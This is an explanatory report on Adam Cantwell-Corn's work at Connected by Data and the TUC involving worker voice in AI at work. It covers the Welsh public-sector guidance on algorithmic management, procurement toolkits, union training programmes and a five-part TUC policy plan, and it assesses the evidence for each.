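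Cantwell-Corn appears to have made no public statement of his own about the Paris summit of February 2025 or the Delhi summit of February 2026. Connected by Data co-hosted an official side event in Paris on including civil society, and helped run research symposiums on public participation alongside both summits. In Delhi, delegates at the British Pavilion heard recordings of school students from Luton talking about AI in education.

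By then the summits had moved away from existential risk, though hardly in the direction the letter's signatories wanted. *The India AI Impact Summit 2026* (Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues, 2026) describes the original vision of a safety summit as diluted over time. techUK's *Key outcomes from the 2026 AI Impact Summit* calls the change a shift "from safety to competitive advantage". After Paris, where Britain and the United States refused to sign the final statement, Connected by Data concluded that the big decisions about AI were out of its control. It saw better prospects in the schools, hospitals and workplaces that were starting to use AI.

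## Why did he turn to trade unions, and what does he propose for AI at work?

Cantwell-Corn turned to trade unions because he thought the question of who controls technology was clearest at work. In his May 2026 leaving post, he described unions as an existing counterweight to employers, technology companies and policymakers. He had made this case when he joined Connected by Data, and Tennison gave him the freedom to build a programme around it. The work took him to working men's clubs at the Port Talbot steelworks and picket lines at Amazon's warehouse in Coventry.

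He had already reported on exploited workers in the ice cream investigation, and the TUC had helped to coordinate the 2023 open letter. Working through unions also avoided the problem of defining a community in Tennison's collective governance, because a union already has members and an employer to negotiate with. But unions represent staff, while patients, pupils or benefit claimants may want something different from the same AI system.

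### Guidance for Welsh public bodies

His longest-running union work was in Wales, where the government, public sector employers and unions agree workforce policy in the Workforce Partnership Council. With Juan Grigera of King's College London, he supported research by Wales TUC, now TUC Cymru, into how workers experienced AI. According to Connected by Data's *Work*, workers in one workshop said that employers monitored them continuously, that their skills were wasting away, and that software sometimes helped to manage them out of their jobs. Computer Weekly reported that Wales TUC then called for new guidance on involving workers and for changes to the council's existing agreements.

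The council later wrote guidance on AI that manages people, and the Welsh Government formally adopted it in December 2024. In *Helping Welsh workers win new standards on AI at work*, Cantwell-Corn (2025) said he had contributed to the guidance through TUC Cymru's reference group on AI. The group also included five unions and other researchers, and the Workforce Partnership Council's *Managing technology that manages people* (2024) thanks Philippa Collins, a law lecturer at the University of Bristol, for a "significant contribution".

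The guidance covers any computer system that makes or supports decisions about staff. The Welsh Government's *Managing technology that manages people* (2025), a shorter version, requires a senior manager to answer for each system and a person to take part in significant decisions about individuals. Managers should be able to ignore the system or turn it off. In a summary for TUC Cymru, *Guidance on using AI and algorithmic management in the Welsh public sector*, Williams adds that employers should not introduce AI to cut staff. If AI saves time, they should train people for other work.

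Because the council agreed the guidance, all devolved public bodies, such as local authorities and NHS trusts, "should" follow it. The short version of the guidance sets no penalty for those that don't, and it doesn't cover private employers. In the Welsh Government's *Wales' public sector leading the way in responsible AI use*, ministers promised a communications programme to embed the guidance in workplaces.

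Nobody appears to have published a count of the bodies that now follow the guidance, or a comparison of workplaces before and after. In November 2026, almost two years after its adoption, TUC Cymru was still complaining that employers often left workers out of discussions about introducing AI (Shipton, 2026, *Employees must have a say before AI is introduced to workplaces*). That complaint covered private employers too, so it does not prove that the guidance failed. The TUC's *Worker-centred technology*, the report behind the complaint, drew on a workshop with just over 20 union representatives and officers. It recommended trying out technology designed around workers' needs in one important Welsh industry, but the trials have yet to happen.

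### Where workers enter a purchase

Many public bodies buy their AI systems, so Cantwell-Corn also worked on procurement. A buyer can change what a system must do, or decide against having one, before it signs a contract, but afterwards the buyer may depend on the supplier. In *The trade union movement and public procurement of data and AI systems*, he invited unions and other groups to a workshop in Cardiff in October 2024 to discuss how workers could use the period before a contract is signed.

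Connected by Data then worked with TUC Cymru to produce a 12-page toolkit, *Worker voice in public sector procurement of digital and AI systems*. Cantwell-Corn aimed it at union representatives and the officials who commission and buy systems. It applies a 2023 Welsh law on social partnership and procurement to AI, and covers the whole buying process. *Building a pro-worker AI innovation strategy*, his 2025 paper for the TUC, calls for workers to be involved in strategy, defining the problem, tender, design and deployment. The Welsh toolkit gives a good idea of what they would do at each stage.

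At the strategy stage, managers and unions list the systems the organisation already uses. They then define the problem and ask whether it needs new technology, and whether the organisation has the data, equipment and skills for it. They choose between building a system and buying one only after answering these questions.

During the tender, they assess the risks to personal data and equality, and the risk of heavier workloads or lost expertise. Managers put workers' concerns to the supplier and plan for the end of the contract. Union representatives may need training or outside advice to follow this, and under the guidance, employers should provide time and money for it. During design, workers comment on the system, and they and their managers agree on who will need training.

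Before deployment, the employer and the union agree on how they will audit the system. Once it is running, union representatives have periodic access to it and can examine the decisions it has made or supported. The employer must remain open to pausing or abandoning it.

The Legal Aid Agency, which pays lawyers in England and Wales for legally aided cases, did almost none of this. In April 2016 it introduced a system that partly automated the assessment of barristers' claims for payment. Connected by Data's *What happens when workers are ignored during digital transformation?* reports that managers had not consulted the caseworkers who assessed the claims, and that the caseworkers then complained of poor training and unrealistic productivity targets. The system accepted some claims without question. At one point its error rate was 19%, compared with 3% for caseworkers.

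The agency overpaid barristers and had to audit and correct the payments, which made more work for its staff. According to Cantwell-Corn's paper, a representative of the civil service union PCS was central to finding and eventually resolving the fault. Under the Welsh approach, caseworkers could have explained much earlier which claims a person needed to question. They could also have run old claims through the system before launch and compared its answers with their own.

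The error rates come without the number of claims or the period they cover, so 19% may have been the rate in a bad month and not the normal rate. A competent trial might also have caught the fault without any union involvement. The case does show that the agency's staff had knowledge it needed and failed to use. It is weak evidence of how accurate modern AI is, because the system was designed a decade ago.

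Many employers consider such choices their "management prerogative", as Connected by Data acknowledges, and don't think they have to negotiate or even consult. They have a reasonable case, since managers answer for the budget and the results, consultation takes time, and staff may resist even a system that works well if it threatens their jobs. Cantwell-Corn replies that workers understand the tasks better than boards or suppliers do, so involving them produces better systems.

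This argument is persuasive when a system is bad, as at the Legal Aid Agency, but much less so when the system is good and the employer wants fewer staff. *Workers and Machines*, a TUC newsletter that Cantwell-Corn signs with a colleague, gives an example from summer 2026, when Ford rehired 300 experienced engineers after its AI quality control proved defective. An executive said the company had given too little attention to their experience, but also that the most experienced people needed to train the AI tools. The newsletter took this to mean that the engineers would lose their jobs again once they had trained the tools. Expertise gives workers a claim to be consulted, but they need bargaining power to protect them from an employer who can copy that expertise.

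### Training unions to bargain

BT, one of the main employers of Communication Workers Union (CWU) members, had announced plans to cut jobs through AI automation, which gave the union an urgent reason to prepare. In *Building worker power on AI with the Communications Workers Union*, Cantwell-Corn described a partnership in the first half of 2025 to build the union's lasting ability to deal with AI. Over five months of workshops, officers and workplace representatives from telecoms, technology and financial services learned to identify the effects of AI and negotiate over them.

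Connected by Data hoped the project would lead towards collective agreements, but it reports none, nor any change at BT. At the TUC's annual Congress in 2026, delegates unanimously passed the CWU's joint motion on AI at work, according to CWU Eastern No5 Branch's *CWU Tech / UTAW* (2026). The union also published an inquiry based on the experiences of members who build and use generative AI. The CWU may well have drawn on the workshops for both the motion and the inquiry, though no source makes the connection.

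Cantwell-Corn's next large project was with education unions and ran from July 2025 to April 2026, with funding from the Ford Foundation. Connected by Data and the TUC organised it, and by then he was working part-time for both. They chose education partly because its unions are strong and had already begun to organise on AI. In the public sector, 49.9% of workers belong to a union, compared with 11.7% in the private sector.

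The TUC's *Lessons from education unions building power on AI* describes seven monthly workshops, beginning in September 2025, for 18 national officers from nine unions. The officers heard from academics, a technology company, an adviser to the Department for Education and an American teachers' union activist, and discussed subjects from government policy to bargaining with a school. Between sessions they were supposed to act on what they had learned.

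The main product was a joint statement signed by ten unions. They accepted that AI could complement human teaching, but said it could not solve underfunding, staff shortages or excessive workloads. They wanted educators and their unions involved in every stage of its adoption, including the decision to buy it. Several unions later used the statement in their submissions to government inquiries.

The officers also said they knew more about AI and felt more confident discussing it. Some unions reorganised, and one officer became the first AI lead in their team. All nine had further work under way when the programme ended, and the group planned to keep holding meetings, chaired by two of the unions.

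These are changes inside unions, and most of the evidence for them comes from the participants. The organisers admitted that they had covered too many topics to agree a common approach to bargaining, and that officers with other duties often did little between sessions. One participant thought unions lacked the leadership for a common political position on AI, and doubted that the TUC should supply it. The programme's stated aim was to build capacity, and it did so to some extent, but the organisers report no school or college that changed its use of AI as a result.

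### The 2025 plan

Cantwell-Corn made his broadest set of proposals in a paper covering five areas, which he wrote as the TUC's policy lead on technology and AI. The TUC later dated it to August 2025 in a submission to Parliament. He argued that the government should shape AI towards good jobs and better public services, not just speed up its adoption.

He wanted the main public bodies that fund research to involve workers and unions when they set strategy, award money and judge results. UK Research and Innovation alone had received £25 billion over three years. His model was the United States, where a 2022 law required part of the National Science Foundation, a federal research funder, to include a worker perspective. The main American union federation then agreed a five-year research partnership with the foundation. The paper warned that the second Trump administration was threatening these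 programmes.

For public services, his main demand was that government build its own AI and digital systems by default, and buy them only where it could show that it lacked the capacity to build them. The public sector was spending £14 billion a year with private technology suppliers, often on poor terms. He suggested that public bodies such as schools buy together to get a better deal. Building in-house would reduce dependence on suppliers, but it requires skilled staff, who according to the paper are in short supply after years of austerity and outsourcing.

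He wanted to share the financial gains from AI mainly through collective bargaining. Unions that win recognition through the statutory procedure have a legal right to bargain over pay, hours and holidays, and he wanted that right to extend to new technology, training and the organisation of work. He also proposed that elected workers make up a third of the board in companies with more than 250 staff, and that the government tax capital gains at the same rates as income.

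He called for a law based on the AI and Employment Bill, a model bill the TUC had already published with Connected by Data as a special adviser. Employers would have to assess a system's effects on workers before using it, and a person would remain accountable for high-risk decisions such as hiring and dismissal. Workers would gain access to data about themselves, and unions could obtain data on behalf of groups, for example to find out how a delivery or taxi app sets pay. This union right applies Tennison's idea of collective data rights to the workplace.

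The last area was help for people whose jobs change or disappear. He asked for an AI workforce plan in every sector of the government's industrial strategy, more training from employers and, later, better social security. One of his examples was self-driving taxis in London, which has 105,000 private hire drivers. The government expected self-driving vehicles to create 40,000 jobs. He called the difference a "numerical deficit", but the shortfall is 65,000 only if every driver loses their work. His other point, that a driver may not be able to do the new jobs, holds however many jobs are lost or created.

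Survation polled an online panel of 2,605 UK adults for the TUC in July 2025. The TUC reported that 51% were concerned about the effect of AI and new technologies on their job, rising to 62% of workers aged 25 to 34. Half thought workers and unions should have an equal say with business over the future of AI, while 17% were opposed. In its press release, the TUC called this a majority, which overstates a figure of 50%. About a third of people took neither side, but supporters outnumbered opponents by almost three to one. The poll does not show how much slower adoption or higher costs people would accept to get that equal say.

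Some of the paper's statements about AI have dated quickly. Cantwell-Corn wrote in 2025 that the systems often failed at tasks and that evidence of productivity gains was inconclusive. He cited Microsoft and Alphabet as saying that AI produced around 30% of the code on some projects. Models have become far more capable since. He had allowed for this, writing that current systems were "the least capable they will ever be", and most of his demands do not depend on AI being unreliable. Further progress is more likely to undermine his judgement that a rapid collapse in employment was unlikely, because he based it partly on the difficulty of fitting general AI systems into real workplaces.

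### Rights or bargaining power?

The proposals on data face an objection from researchers who share many of his aims. For *What do data rights do for workers?*, Dencik, Brand and Murphy (2024) reviewed union documents and interviewed 15 British trade unions. They found that unions saw tactical advantages in data rights, such as learning how an employer's software works, but argued that these rights are only fully meaningful where workers already have some power over decisions. Otherwise, campaigning for them can distract unions from building that power, and may even make oppressive technology look legitimate.

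A warehouse might set each worker's targets by algorithm. If a worker uses her data rights to get an explanation, she may learn that the software set her target 20% higher than last year's. She still has to meet it, and the employer can point out that it has been transparent. If a union can negotiate the target, the same information becomes useful, because the union can use it to decide what to ask for and to check whether the employer is keeping to the agreement.

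Cantwell-Corn's emphasis on collective bargaining answers much of this objection. He wanted data rights partly so that workers could bargain better, and the law to make technology a subject for bargaining. In March 2026, without waiting for Parliament, the TUC brought together more than 50 union representatives, lawyers and others to turn its model bill into clauses for agreements with employers, as an earlier issue of *Workers and Machines* reported.

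His proposal works only where unions are strong enough to bargain. In the private sector, where barely one in nine workers is a union member, many people would have the data rights but no union to use them. Dencik and colleagues also cite research questioning whether unions can still rely on collective bargaining after decades of fragmentation and deregulation. In Sweden, which Cantwell-Corn's newsletter holds up as an example, collective agreements cover 88% of workers. He acknowledged the gap and proposed agreements for whole sectors, but British industrial relations would have to change a great deal before these did much about AI.

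Where a union has that strength, bargaining can produce firmer commitments than guidance can. For example, the performers' union Equity won rules on digital recreations of actors in a 2026 agreement with independent television producers in Wales. No source credits Cantwell-Corn with a part in that agreement.

### Full time at the TUC

Since his move, Cantwell-Corn has represented the TUC at the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee's inquiry into AI and work, where the discussion ranged from algorithms that set gig workers' pay to programmers losing their skills. He and his colleague have been recruiting union officers for a new project on AI problems in workplaces. The TUC also spent the summer preparing its response to a government consultation on surveillance at work.

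The TUC's written submission to the same committee, *Artificial intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), appeared on 22 July. It summarises his five-part plan and repeats most of the demands, but it names no author, so it is safer to treat it as the organisation's work than as his. The Employment Rights Act had by then strengthened unions' bargaining rights, but the TUC was still asking the government to extend them to new technology.

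The submission cites newer evidence on jobs from a King's College London study of British firms whose work was highly exposed to AI. The study found that these firms had cut employment by 4.5% on average and junior posts by 5.8%, while average pay rose by more than £1,300. The submission is less convincing on productivity. It relies partly on an experiment by the research group METR in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI, but they were using tools from early 2025 that were well out of date by July 2026.

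Cantwell-Corn's 2025 paper suggested renewing the Union Learning Fund, a training scheme that the previous Conservative government had scrapped, to help teach AI skills. The Chancellor restored the fund in September 2026 (TUC, 2026), which brings the request closer to being met, but there is no evidence that the paper influenced the decision.

His argument for building systems in-house has also become part of a larger TUC campaign. In November 2026 the federation called for the NHS to replace the American company Palantir's software, which connects separate health service IT systems, with an NHS-led alternative. The TUC's *We're calling for an NHS-led alternative to Palantir* (2026) quotes an NHS data scientist who found the software complicated and thought its designer did not know how staff use the data.
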